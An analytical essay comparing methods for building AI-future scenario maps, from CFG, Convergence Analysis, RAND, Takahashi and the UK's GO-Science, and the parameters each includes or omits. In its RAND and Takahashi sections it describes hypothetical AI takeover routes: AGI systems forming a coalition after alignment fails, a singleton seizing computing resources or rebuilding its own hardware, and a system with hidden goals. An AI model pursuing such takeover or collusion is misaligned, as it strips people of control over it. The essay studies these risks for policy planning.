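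The panel received the first drafts in September 2024 and discussed them in November. By then CFG had turned the map into stories. The experts could question a scenario or suggest a missing one, but CFG doesn't mention asking them to check the rules. Such a check might have caught the reversed value for guardrails.

CFG changed its set of futures in response to the experts. It had assumed that a state-backed race would end in war, but some experts thought a long, tense standoff was at least as plausible. CFG kept the war scenario and added another, Multipolar World. It also wrote more about how AI would affect major economies.

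DeepSeek's releases led CFG to conclude that the American lead might shrink and that more countries might take part in advanced development, so it also rewrote an ending of Take-off to include a wider range of developers. This change conflicts with CFG's background research, in which it expects open-weight developers to fall behind if progress is fast, because closed companies can use their best models to extend their lead. In Take-off, UnboundAI publishes superintelligent models two months after FrontierAI releases its system. No parameter or rule had changed, so the revision shows how much the stories depended on recent news.

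CFG admits that it made the DeepSeek changes without structured feedback from outside experts, that the panel may have lacked some perspectives, and that some experts could not take part fully. The scenarios contain little about particular industries or everyday disruption because CFG wanted to keep them short enough for policymakers.

CFG considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it, because it wanted readers to take every future seriously and think about the decisions leading to it, rather than skip to the most likely one. That choice is sensible, since neither the exclusion rules nor the grouping measured likelihood, but it also limits the conclusions CFG can draw. The main argument in CFG's press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, is that all the scenarios bring major change. CFG selected those scenarios partly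 for their relevance to policy, so the lack of an uneventful one cannot show that an uneventful future is impossible.

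## Convergence Analysis: generating scenarios in order to test strategies

GO-Science and CFG wrote scenarios mainly for policymakers to use in their own planning. Convergence Analysis, a non-profit research group, planned to test strategies itself across a map of scenarios and recommend the best. It focuses on existential risk from AI, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (February 2024) explains the approach, and *AI Clarity* (April 2024) sets out the research agenda. Convergence Analysis doesn't seem to have ever generated the full map. The closest it came was comparing three strategies on two parameters.

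The group turned to scenarios because forecasts about AI had done poorly. On the forecasting site Metaculus, predictions on yes-or-no questions about AI had a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, skilled forecasters and subject experts argued for months about the chance of extinction from AI and still disagreed.

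Testing strategies against scenarios still requires forecasts. Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some futures and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which futures are more likely. A map can help identify the questions worth forecasting.

### The order of work

The agenda has seven steps:

1. Identify routes to existential catastrophe.
2. Collect scenarios that other people have published.
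3. Select the parameters on which scenarios differ.
4. Generate further scenarios by combining values of those parameters.
5. Collect proposed strategies for AI safety and governance.
6. Evaluate each strategy across the scenarios.
7. Recommend the strategies that best reduce existential risk across all plausible scenarios.

Step 4 is the morphological step, and the agenda describes it in the least detail. The summary and conclusion promise new scenarios, but the detailed plan covers only collecting scenarios, choosing parameters and judging plausibility, not how to make the combinations.

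Convergence calls its parameters "strategic parameters", a term from Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. They are features of the world that largely determine which policies are necessary or workable. Some are beyond anyone's control, such as whether general intelligence comes with a tendency to pursue goals. Others, such as international safety standards, could be brought about by people. Whether a parameter is fixed or a choice can depend on the actor. A small charity can treat the absence of international standards as part of the scenario, but a government that could negotiate such standards should treat them as part of its strategy.

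BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives four example parameters in its notes on the February post: the time until transformative AI, takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment and the technical paradigm (the basic design of the system). Transformative AI would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* (2024) defends this milestone partly on the ground that it doesn't depend on any specific form of AI. The milestone therefore suits a map, because the paradigm can vary freely. Convergence did not settle on a final list of parameters or values, and thinks no single list is right for every purpose.

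A threat model describes how an existential catastrophe could happen. Convergence Analysis sorts threat models by cause: people misuse AI, competition drives developers to take risks, complex systems fail by accident, or AI systems pursue their own goals. It acknowledges that these categories also include smaller disasters, such as the 2010 stock market "flash crash", which automated trading contributed to.

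A theory of victory describes how humanity could avoid existential catastrophe. In one example, modelled on nuclear power, a serious accident causes a public outcry and governments regulate AI strictly. Convergence wants such theories to be sustainable, which means that the risk should keep falling. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century. A constant risk could still be acceptable if it were low enough. At one in a million a year, the same sum gives about 0.01 per cent.

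In February, Convergence used threat models and theories of victory as standards for judging a strategy within a scenario. The April agenda instead defines threat models as scenarios that end in catastrophe and theories of victory as scenarios that avert it. This causes a problem for the later steps, because no strategy can succeed in a scenario that ends in catastrophe by definition. A map for testing strategies therefore has to leave the outcome open.

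### Nearly ten million configurations

Convergence Analysis combines three timelines ("business as usual", AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about 5 years) with three levels of alignment difficulty (optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic). With only two parameters, an analyst can easily reason through all nine configurations. Convergence puts the usual limit for this method at four to six parameters, depending on how many values each has.

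BlueDot Impact shows what happens beyond that limit. Ten parameters with five values each give

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

configurations. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need almost 19 years without a break, and would have assessed only one strategy. BlueDot's notes list five ways round the problem. Convergence had illustrated three of them with published studies.

The simplest approach is to evaluate parameters one at a time. Hua and Belfield did this in a study of whether EU competition law would stay enforceable as AI develops. Four of their parameters have three values and one has six, which makes 3⁴ × 6 = 486 configurations but only 18 values to consider. However, this approach ignores interactions between parameters. In a hypothetical example from Convergence Analysis, someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in 5, and easy alignment to hard. But if alignment is easy, AGI may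 do more good than harm, and the same person might then want it sooner.

The example can be put more exactly. Judging parameters separately works if the value V of a future with timeline t and alignment difficulty a is a sum of two independent parts:

V(t, a) = f(t) + g(a)

The difference between a 20-year and a 5-year timeline is then f(20) − f(5), regardless of how hard alignment is. No choice of f and g can represent a case where the longer timeline is better if alignment is hard and worse if it is easy.

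Another option is to survey experts and keep the clusters of values they rate alike, as Kilian and colleagues did. Convergence Analysis warns that such clusters are only as predictive as the forecasts behind them. That may be too strict, because experts can disagree about when AGI will arrive and still agree on what an early arrival would lead to. But a survey would have to ask about those links directly, and 14 parameters form 91 pairs. Clusters also leave out whatever the experts haven't thought of, and that is where unfamiliar interactions are most likely to be.

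An analyst can instead drop implausible combinations, the usual morphological step. BlueDot's example has 45 pairs of parameters, which gives 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values, and a group could judge these with patience. How much this helps depends heavily on how strict the group is. Each configuration contains 45 pairs, so if the group rejected a tenth of all pairs at random, about 0.9⁴⁵ of the configurations would survive, or 85,000. If it rejected a quarter, about 23 would. Real rejections aren't random, but a modest change in what people consider implausible can take a map this large from unmanageable to nearly empty. This method keeps the interactions in the configurations that survive, but it loses any future that the group wrongly considers impossible.

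Analysts can also keep only the most relevant, severe or likely values of each parameter. Two values instead of five would leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Keeping only likely values removes rare disasters, while keeping only severe ones removes futures in which a drastic policy proves unnecessary. Relevance depends on who will use the strategy. Convergence concentrated on short timelines, which it thought especially dangerous because society would have little time to prepare. Kristoffersson and Cheng (2024), in *Announcing Convergence Analysis*, set the initial limit at 15 years. Fixing one parameter in this way still leaves nearly two million of BlueDot's configurations. It also prevents analysts from noticing when a strategy suited to a short timeline would do harm on a long one.

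The remaining option relies on parameters that each push risk in a predictable direction, whatever the values of the others. The analyst can then find the most dangerous configuration by setting every parameter to its worst value, without listing the other configurations. BlueDot's example is Clarke and colleagues' *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, which connects 26 parameters in a diagram of how they influence each other and the chance of catastrophe, so a strategy can be shown as a change to one parameter.

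Convergence Analysis considers such a diagram fragile because someone has to get the causal links right in advance for an unprecedented and complex process. The shortcut also fails when parameters interact as in its timeline example, because a short timeline could then either raise or lower the risk. And the worst values of ten parameters may be incompatible, so the most dangerous configuration still needs a consistency check.

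### One strategy in three configurations

The programme's fullest test of strategies came in December 2024. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compared three strategies across a range of timelines, from about 3 years to more than 30, and of alignment difficulty, from very easy to impossible:

- **Cooperative Development:** national and international regulation gives trustworthy developers an advantage, and their AI systems help to protect everyone else.
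- **Strategic Advantage:** the United States or a group of allies nationalises AI laboratories, in law or in effect, and races to get ahead.
- **Global Moratorium:** countries jointly slow or halt the most advanced development to gain time for safety work.

Strategic Advantage shows why the two parameters have to be considered together:

| Time to transformative AI | Alignment | Verdict on Strategic Advantage |
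|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Easy | Favoured: cooperation is hard to arrange in time, and a strong lead could limit misuse |
| Over 20 years | Easy | Worse than Cooperative Development: it speeds up AI and international rivalry without securing the advantage any sooner |
| Under 5 years | Very hard | Worse than a moratorium: nobody can control the technology, so it doesn't matter who wins |

A short timeline favours racing if alignment is easy but makes racing disastrous if alignment is very hard, so an analyst can't judge racing by timelines alone. Even if alignment is easy, Martin, Bullock and Katzke lean towards a moratorium when transformative AI is extremely close (they give 2027), because of misuse and social instability.

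Martin, Bullock and Katzke reached these verdicts using their own judgement rather than a model. They assume that all three strategies are feasible, although they think a moratorium would be the hardest to achieve. They also assume that the reader has no prior preference among the strategies, which they admit is unrealistic. Someone who expects a race to cause a war should rate Strategic Advantage lower in every configuration.

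They kept the map to two parameters partly by arguing that two others vary with them. In their view, longer timelines generally imply a slower takeoff, and harder alignment generally gives attackers a greater advantage over defenders. The link between timelines and takeoff is doubtful, because AI could stagnate for 20 years and then advance suddenly. A strategy that relied on two decades of gradual adaptation would be poorly suited to that.

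A harder problem is that a government has to choose before it knows which configuration it is in. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unnecessary moratorium costs 1 unit and a race to build uncontrollable AI costs 100. With a probability p that alignment is very hard, the moratorium has the lower expected cost if

1 × (1 − p) < 100 × p

which is true for any p above about 1 per cent. So Strategic Advantage could be the best choice in the configuration that a government thinks most likely and still be the wrong choice overall. The answer would change if a moratorium were likely to become permanent and forgo the benefits of AI for good, because its cost would then be far higher.

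### What Convergence delivered

Kristoffersson and Cheng promised in March 2024 to compile the scenario research into two major technical reports that year. The *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* (2025) lists ten articles and reports from the scenario programme, totalling more than 170 pages. The list includes neither a full set of combinations nor a ranking of strategies across such a set.

Most of this work dealt with one or two parameters at a time. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* (2024) reviewed predictions for a single parameter. Another article described four scenarios based on whether transformative AI develops agency and seeks power by default. In June 2024 the group published three theories of victory: an international moratorium, oversight by a dominant "AI Leviathan", and faster development of defensive technology. Starting with few parameters was consistent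 with the February post, which had recommended narrow scopes for initial research.

The most systematic set of scenarios appeared in February 2025. Qureshi (2025), in *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, asked how transformative AI could arrive by 2035 and used four parameters:

- whether developers can keep scaling up computing power, or run into a serious bottleneck
- whether wider feedback loops, such as reinvested profits, overcome any bottleneck
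- whether AI systems begin to drive their own improvement within ten years
- whether that improvement accelerates progress, merely sustains it or falls short

Crossing these would give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 configurations. Qureshi instead arranged them as a decision tree, in which some questions arise only after certain answers. For example, the question of how strong self-improvement is arises only if it begins, so the tree avoids many meaningless combinations without exclusion rules. Five branches lead to transformative AI by 2035. They include "Straight Path", in which scaling alone is enough, and "New Engine", in which scaling stalls but AI-driven research more than compensates.

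The tree loses some detail. "Rising Tide", in which reinvestment overcomes the bottleneck, covers futures with and without self-improvement, although the two might call for very different safety measures. Qureshi also had to add two scenarios from outside the tree, one that depends on a hybrid of language models and other methods, and one that depends on a network of narrow systems. Both involve a new technical paradigm, which was one of BlueDot's four examples but isn't a parameter of the tree.

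Qureshi argues that having several routes should strengthen belief in short timelines. Several independent routes would make early arrival more likely than any one alone. But the number of routes is weak evidence, because it depends on how finely the analyst divides them. "New Spark" and "New Engine", for example, differ only in how strong self-improvement is. When a reader asked for probabilities, Qureshi replied that a first attempt at a quantitative model had been "wildly sensitive" to small changes in each parameter.

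In July 2024 Convergence also started the AI Scenarios Network, which it describes as the first coalition of scenario researchers from different organisations, with more than 30 members. CFG, which took part while developing its own scenarios, calls it an "informal study group".

The programme then moved towards economics. In October 2024 Convergence held the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston with Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk. Twenty-five economists, policy experts and forecasters examined the economic effects of three ready-made scenarios for AI progress. By March 2025 the group's largest project was the AGI Social Contract, a collection of essays and research on economic policy after AGI. Convergence reported at the time that its funding would run out in June and that it needed another $440,000 to continue to the end of the year.

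## Two maps built without crossing every parameter: RAND's eight futures and Takahashi's branch points

Koichi Takahashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, arranged AI futures in a decision tree similar to Qureshi's, but earlier, in 2018. In 2025 RAND, an American policy research organisation, instead crossed only two parameters and left everything else to the scenario narratives. Both methods take less work than crossing every parameter, but they can leave out futures that nobody decided to exclude.

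### RAND's eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) set out to show American policymakers how AGI could change the balance of power between countries. They assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and they picked futures for their impact rather than their likelihood. They started with a literature review and draft scenarios about how well the world would govern AGI, ranging from a "New Renaissance" under human control to anarchy. They then discussed the drafts in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers.

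In the interviews, experts kept bringing up centralisation, meaning whether one actor or many would develop AGI, and they resisted describing the outcome as a simple American win or loss. Pavel and colleagues therefore changed the design to a grid with two levels of centralisation and four outcomes, and wrote one scenario for each of the eight cells. The Corked Bottle is the only draft scenario that kept its name.

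They call centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development. If training AGI takes vast computing power, few actors can afford to do it, but a breakthrough that made training cheap would allow many more to. Centralisation is also a useful parameter for policymakers because governments can influence it, for example through export controls on chips.

| Scenario | Developers | Who gains power | What the story assumes |
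|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Many | United States and its allies | The allies deny rivals chips and data; defence keeps pace with attack |
| Cold War 2 | Many | US adversaries, mainly China | AGI stays expensive, so only states and large companies can build it |
| The Wild Frontier | Many | Companies and non-state groups, at the expense of states | AGI is cheap, or spreads through theft and open models |
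| The Corked Bottle | Many | Nobody | An early accident leads to a treaty |
| The New '90s | One | United States | AI favours attackers, so the US government takes control of it; rivals trail by over a year |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One | China | AGI suits authoritarian governments, for example by improving surveillance |
| The AGI Coup | One | A coalition of AGI systems | Alignment fails and the systems work together |
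| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One | Nobody | China expects to fall behind for good and considers using force |

Each cell has exactly one scenario. With only two parameters, each pair of values is a complete configuration, so a consistency check would have taken just eight judgements. Pavel and colleagues rejected none of the eight, although they acknowledge that the two axes influence each other.

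Some stories don't fit their cells. Pavel and colleagues define the "halted" outcome as AGI development stopping before it can affect geopolitics. But in The Corked Bottle, the United States and China secretly continue development, and the treaty only slows them down. Mushroom Cloud Computing ends before any halt, with China threatening Taiwan and a risk of war. The AGI Coup is in the row for one developer, yet several companies build the systems, and the single dominant actor is the coalition that the systems form afterwards.

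An analyst who applied the definitions strictly might have left one or two cells empty. Still, trying to fill them was probably useful. None of the drafts included a war over AGI, and filling the grid meant asking what could stop development when one country is ahead.

Pavel and colleagues also considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else. They merged it into the first two outcomes because one side usually gains more. It seems to have ended up in Cold War 2, where the two powers reach rough parity and each tries to make other countries dependent on its AGI. That cell therefore covers two outcomes, and no scenario is about a country such as Brazil or India losing power.

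### Takahashi's six constraints

While Pavel and colleagues took AGI for granted, Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, considered what might limit it. The paper is a translation of the 2018 Japanese original and describes four outcomes:

- upper bound: machines stay below human level and cannot act without human instructions
- ecosystem: many autonomous agents depend on one another, and people rely on them too much to switch them off
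- multipolar: one superintelligent system could in principle dominate, but treaties or rivalry prevent it
- singleton: one system gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as an effective answer to every move its opponents could make

Which of these comes about depends largely on six constraints. The **autonomy** constraint is whether people can design a machine that handles unfamiliar situations by itself. Takahashi sees no physical barrier, since the brain does this, but in 2018 nobody knew what it would cost. The **self-improvement** constraint is whether a machine can design a better version of itself without extra computing power. This is much easier if the design is modular, because improving one module at a time means searching through far fewer possibilities than improving everything at once.

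AI development has to overcome only one of these two constraints to get past the upper bound, because people might build human-level AI directly or build something weaker that redesigns itself. The upper bound looks much less likely than it did in 2018, now that AI agents can complete software tasks that take a person a day or more.

The **thermodynamic** constraint concerns energy. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

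k × T × ln 2 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules

of heat at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This is called the Landauer limit. A switch in a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times as much. By Takahashi's estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules for each, which is also far above the limit. So physics allows machines as efficient as the brain, but a system far beyond human ability would need a great deal of energy if it ran on conventional computers.

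Takahashi originally left open the possibility that quantum computers and other machines that can calculate without erasing information could get around this limit. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) returned to the problem in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. In their post *Bits per Joule*, they explain that a quantum computer is still subject to the limit when it prepares and measures its quantum bits. That rules out endless gains in efficiency, but current technology is so far from the limit that we can infer little from this about the next few decades.

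The **physical infrastructure** constraint is the time it takes to develop better hardware. To exploit a new physical effect, a system has to run experiments, which take as long as the physical process itself. Simulation often doesn't help, because simulating the basic properties of matter is usually slower than observing them. These delays, together with thermodynamics, limit how quickly a system can improve itself from within.

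The constraint on **relative advantage** is that a system cannot control a rival by being only slightly smarter. To stay ahead, it has to predict what its rivals will do, which gets harder very quickly the further ahead it looks. If each step into the future doubles the number of possibilities, doubling the system's computing power lets it predict only one step further. It would therefore need an enormous lead, unless it gained a temporary one by luck and made it permanent before its rivals caught up.

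The **locality** constraint comes from the speed of light. A system spread over a large area has to wait for signals from its distant parts, and copies that act separately have to agree on what to do. This makes it harder for a system to dominate by acquiring more computers. But a signal at that speed reaches the other side of the Earth in about 67 milliseconds, less than the 100 milliseconds Takahashi gives for a human response. Locality may therefore protect rival AI systems from each other without doing much to protect people. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that one system could still gain a decisive advantage on Earth.

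### From 64 combinations to seven routes

If each constraint either holds or does not, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Takahashi writes that a singleton has to overcome or avoid all the constraints. If any that remain after the upper bound lead to an ecosystem, seven routes cover all 64:

| Route | Outcome | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot redesign itself, and people cannot build autonomous AI | Upper bound | 16 |
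| AI cannot redesign itself, but people can build autonomous AI | Ecosystem | 16 |
| AI can redesign itself, but thermodynamics limits it | Ecosystem | 16 |
| It overcomes thermodynamics, but hardware development limits it | Ecosystem | 8 |
| It overcomes both, but cannot gain enough of an advantage over rivals | Ecosystem | 4 |
| It overcomes all three, but locality limits it | Ecosystem | 2 |
| It overcomes every constraint | Multipolar or singleton | 2 |

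Asking the questions in this order saves work because one answer can make several others irrelevant. If AI never reaches human level, for example, it doesn't matter whether the speed of light would have prevented it from taking over the world. That one answer removes four questions and covers 16 combinations. Similarly, an AI that can redesign itself doesn't need people to have solved autonomy first, so each of the last five routes includes combinations with and without that constraint.

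The numbers depend on how an analyst reads Takahashi's argument. Takahashi describes two separate paths to a singleton. An AI could expand outward by seizing most of the world's computing resources, which requires overcoming relative advantage and locality. Or it could expand inward by rebuilding its own hardware, where the main obstacles are thermodynamics and slow experiments. If either path is enough for an AI that can redesign itself, the number of combinations that leave a singleton possible rises from 2 to 14, and the number leading to an ecosystem falls from 46 to 34.

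Takahashi also assumes that technology spreads at a steady rate and that imbalances of power even out over time. These assumptions make a singleton less likely before any of the six constraints is considered, and a reader who expects the leading developer to keep its methods secret may reject the assumptions.

### Gaps, order and effort

Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable. Crossing every parameter partly guards against this, because it lists combinations that nobody has imagined. RAND's grid has no empty cells only because it leaves out most of what separates the stories. Four assumptions account for much of the difference: whether AGI is expensive, whether AI favours attackers, whether alignment succeeds, and whether AGI suits authoritarian governments. Crossing these with centralisation, each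 as a yes-or-no parameter, would give 32 starting points, before considering who gains power.

One of these is an American lead in a technology that favours authoritarian rule. In RAND's stories, that kind of technology appears only alongside Chinese dominance, and The New '90s assumes that AGI does not undermine the legitimacy of the state. Yet some interviewees worried that concentrated power would threaten democracy. If Pavel and colleagues had crossed every parameter, this future would have been on their list, and they would have had to decide whether to write about it.

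Takahashi's tree also gives the same label to an ecosystem of agents that people designed and understand and to one of self-improving systems limited only by the speed of light, although the second would be far harder to govern. Takahashi mentions that ecosystems could range in intelligence from below human level to far above it, but doesn't treat these as separate outcomes.

Listing all 64 combinations also reveals a missing parameter. When AI overcomes every constraint, the outcome could be either multipolar or a singleton, and none of the six constraints determines which. Takahashi suggests that it may depend on whether designers can limit a system's tendency to acquire resources. Adding this alignment question as a seventh parameter would double the map to 128 combinations.

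Crossing every parameter is less good at showing the order of events. The Corked Bottle and The Wild Frontier are separate cells in RAND's grid, but Pavel and colleagues explain that the accident in The Corked Bottle has to happen early enough for governments to stop AGI from spreading. If the accident happened a few years later, the world might end up in The Wild Frontier. Mushroom Cloud Computing could begin as The New '90s, with China reacting to a growing American lead. Adding more parameters would not show these connections, because a configuration lists parameter values without the events that led to them.

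Branching maps can show some of this history. *Investigating Alternative Futures*, an essay on LessWrong, contains a flowchart of yes-or-no questions leading to five possible worlds, and marks which branches depend on people and which on the AI. If people control a superintelligent system for a while, the chart can lead back to the status quo, where they face the same questions again. But the branches in a tree aren't always in chronological order. Takahashi's constraints, for example, are mostly hurdles that a system might encounter in any order.

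Ordered branches also make it easier to add probabilities. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the first branch point is whether transformative AI arrives within a given period, with probability p₁, and the next is whether it takes over. If the chance of takeover after arrival is p₂, the overall chance of takeover is p₁ × p₂. An analyst can revise p₂ without changing p₁. To add probabilities to a full map, the analyst would have to work out how all its parameters depend on each other.

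Takahashi's tree saves little effort on a map this small. It takes at most five questions to reach an outcome, while a cross-consistency assessment of the same six constraints would take only 60 judgements, a day's work for a small group. The saving grows with the size of the map, because an assessment requires checking each new parameter against all the others, while a tree may need just one more question on one branch.

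Most of RAND's work went into the interviews and the writing. CFG started from 512 configurations and wrote only ten endings, so crossing every parameter doesn't require writing more stories. Pavel and colleagues could have listed their 32 starting points in an afternoon and still published eight scenarios, though explaining why they chose those eight would have been harder.

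## Which parameters the maps use and which they leave out

RAND's grid left out futures because it had only two parameters. Larger maps also leave out futures, though fewer, because no map can show a difference that none of its parameters describes. The table lists eleven differences and shows where each appears in five sets of parameters. "Part of" means that the difference shares a parameter with something else. Convergence Analysis never settled on a list, so its column contains the examples from its February 2024 post. The CFG column covers only the nine parameters that CFG kept.

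| Item | Kilian and colleagues | GO-Science 2023 | GO-Science 2026 | CFG | Convergence Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Parameter | Parameter | Parameter | Two parameters: agents, automated research | Absent |
| Takeoff speed | Parameter | Part of capability | Part of capability | Absent | Parameter |
| Timing | Parameter | Part of capability | Part of capability | Absent | Parameter |
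| Number of leading developers | Part of distribution | Part of ownership and access | Part of distribution and access | Part of clear front-runner | Absent |
| Openness of weights | Part of distribution | Part of ownership and access | Part of distribution and access | Parameter | Absent |
| Alignment | Part of three parameters | Part of safety | Part of security | Parameter | Parameter |
| Misuse | Part of main class of risk | Part of use | Part of security | Parameter | Absent |
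| Governance | Two parameters: international, corporate | Part of geopolitical context | Part of global cooperation | Parameter | Parameter |
| International rivalry | Part of race dynamics | Part of geopolitical context | Part of global cooperation | Parameter | Absent |
| Adoption | Absent | Parameter | Parameter | Absent | Absent |
| Labour | Absent | Part of use | Parameter | Absent | Absent |

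Only alignment and governance appear in some form in all five columns, and no item has its own parameter in every column. Some gaps reflect who the maps are for. For example, adoption and labour appear only on the UK maps, whose readers run public services and are held responsible for unemployment.

None of the maps gives the number of leading developers its own parameter, although RAND's researchers considered it perhaps the most crucial factor. CFG's front-runner parameter distinguishes only between one leader and several. The other maps combine the number of developers with openness in a single parameter, so Kilian and colleagues have no value for a future in which two companies lead and both publish their model weights. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law, which Convergence Analysis reviewed, does have a separate parameter for the number of actors, with three values. The study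 needed one because competition law depends on how many firms there are.

The maps disagree most about takeoff speed. Kilian and colleagues gave it four values. GO-Science fixes the date at 2030 and asks how capable AI will be by then, so one score covers capability, timing and speed. At the top of its 2026 scale, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and progress is accelerating. The scale has no exact score for a future in which AI reaches that level through steady progress, although steady progress would give governments much more warning.

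CFG leaves out sudden takeoff on the grounds that it mainly makes misalignment more likely. But speed would matter even if researchers had solved alignment, because a three-week takeoff would leave governments no time to negotiate a treaty or prepare for unemployment.

### What merging hides

Combining two items in one parameter keeps a map small, but it can remove combinations that no one has judged impossible. Take alignment and misuse. If each can be good or bad, there are four combinations:

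- AI systems do what their developers intend, and misuse is rare
- they do what their developers intend, but misuse is widespread
- they pursue other goals, but misuse is rare
- they pursue other goals, and misuse is widespread

Only the first and last combinations fit clearly on a single scale from insecure to secure. GO-Science put both items on such a scale in 2026, although in 2023 it had listed misuse under its parameter for use. In its Take-Off scenario, the leading system has hidden goals, but its safeguards are hard to break. This is closest to the third combination, yet the scenario scores 1 for security, a level defined by severe and widespread misuse as well as loss of control. In Transformation Economy, systems mostly act as intended, but open-weight models give attackers significant help. This is closer to the second combination, and the scenario scores 4 for security.

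Merging parameters also makes pairs of values harder to judge, because a single mark can't record opposing effects. For example, whether open-weight models are compatible with high security depends on which part of security is meant. GO-Science points out that users can easily remove an open model's safeguards, which makes misuse more likely, but also that outsiders can study the model's inner workings and search it for flaws, which helps with alignment.

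An analyst can merge items without losing information by listing every combination as a separate value. Hua and Belfield used one parameter with six values to cover both whether the actors are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. Convergence Analysis describes this as really two parameters. A merged security parameter could use the four combinations above as its values.

### What splitting costs

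Splitting a parameter has the opposite problem, because the new parameters may depend on each other. Kilian and colleagues spread alignment over three parameters: the main class of risk, the technical safety risk and the safety techniques that developers need. If the main class of risk is misuse, then by definition "alignment is under control". But every configuration also needs a value for technical safety risk, and all three possible values describe an alignment problem that remains unsolved or hard to detect.

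Read literally, the definitions therefore make every configuration with misuse as the main risk contradictory, which is a third of the map (5,038,848 configurations). "Under control" could be read more generously to allow for some remaining problems, but the definitions for technical safety risk include a high potential to lose control and misalignment that nobody can detect. The technical safety risk parameter needs a fourth value, in which alignment causes no serious danger.

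Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their parameters depend on others and that this worried some participants. The team planned to address these dependencies after the survey, but the contradiction remained.

Even when one parameter depends on another, it can make sense to separate them. GO-Science notes that significant labour displacement would require higher adoption, but high adoption would not necessarily cause displacement. The Augmented Growth and Take-Off scenarios both score 4 for adoption, but they score 2 and 5 respectively for displacement.

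A parameter can depend heavily on another and still add futures to the map. Two unrelated yes-or-no parameters give four possible combinations. Three remain if the second can be "yes" only when the first is, just as mass displacement can occur only with wide adoption. If the first completely determines the second, only two remain, and the second adds nothing.

### Independence against coverage

CFG's search for causally independent parameters was stricter than this. It dropped job loss because it considered it an effect of AI's autonomy. Yet equally capable AI displaces far more workers in the Transformation Economy scenario than in Augmented Growth, so job loss may also depend on other things. The scenarios are imagined, but there is some evidence behind them. GO-Science cites research in which 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even if they rated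 the AI's advice more highly. If customers share this preference, some jobs may survive after AI can do them.

CFG had a better case for dropping rapid uptake of AI, which it defined as more than a billion people using AI every week. CFG said it did so because uptake depends on capability, alignment and competition. A simpler reason is that uptake had almost reached that threshold, since ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to GO-Science.

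Upstream factors can matter to policy too. CFG left out information security at AI companies because it works mainly through two other parameters: leaks make powerful open models more likely, and theft helps China catch up. But a US lead narrowed by theft has the same value on the map as one narrowed by better Chinese research. A government choosing where to spend money would need to know the cause, because better security at American companies would reduce theft but do little about Chinese research.

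Covering everything would make the map unmanageable. GO-Science divides its six parameters into 28 smaller uncertainties. If each of these were a yes-or-no parameter, there would be 2²⁸ = 268,435,456 configurations and 1,512 pairs of values to judge. A committee could judge the pairs in a few weeks, but it would then have to group a huge number of configurations into a handful of stories, which would remove most of the detail.

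### What a yes or no discards

A yes-or-no parameter does not distinguish between cases on the same side of its threshold. CFG's map sets the threshold at a threefold speed-up of AI research, which would fit a year of work into four months. A thirtyfold speed-up would fit it into 12 days. Both have the same value on the map, although regulators might keep up with the first and could not keep up with the second. The 50 per cent speed-up in CFG's Big AI scenario is below the threshold, so it has the same value as no speed-up.

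CFG requires an international agreement to have at least 20 participants, so a binding treaty between the United States and China alone would count as a "no". This omission is more important, because such a treaty might restrain every developer able to build AGI soon. GO-Science reports that only American and Chinese laboratories have the resources to achieve AGI in the next five years.

Adding a middle value for a US–China treaty would raise the number of configurations from 512 to 768, but the number of pairs to judge only from 144 to 160. Most of the extra work would come later, in deciding whether the additional futures deserve their own scenarios.

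The same applies to rivalry, which is a "yes" only if both the US and Chinese governments have launched big projects. If only Washington had started one, the map would show no escalation, even though diplomacy may have its best chance of preventing a race at that point.

### Three conditions of 2026

None of the maps has a separate parameter for whether developers keep their strongest models for internal use, whether governments can use or test models before the public gets them, or whether developers agree among themselves to slow down. All three conditions matter to AI policy in 2026.

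The closest match to a parameter for internal use of AI systems is GO-Science's 2026 scale for distribution and access, where the lowest level includes "contained releases" that limit public access to the best systems. At that level, a few companies and countries also monopolise the frontier, so a future in which many companies compete and each keeps its best model to itself fits neither end of the scale. Kilian and colleagues include a value for an advanced system confined to one laboratory or government programme, but not for several laboratories that all hold their systems back.

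CFG's definition of automated AI research covers abilities that nobody uses, and its estimates of training compute include models that developers never release. The map therefore shows progress even when it is secret, but not who benefits from it. If only the developers can use the best models, they can speed up their own research while everyone else judges AI by weaker ones. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would take effect too late. A useful parameter would measure how far public models lag behind internal ones, with values such as no lag, a few months and more than a year.

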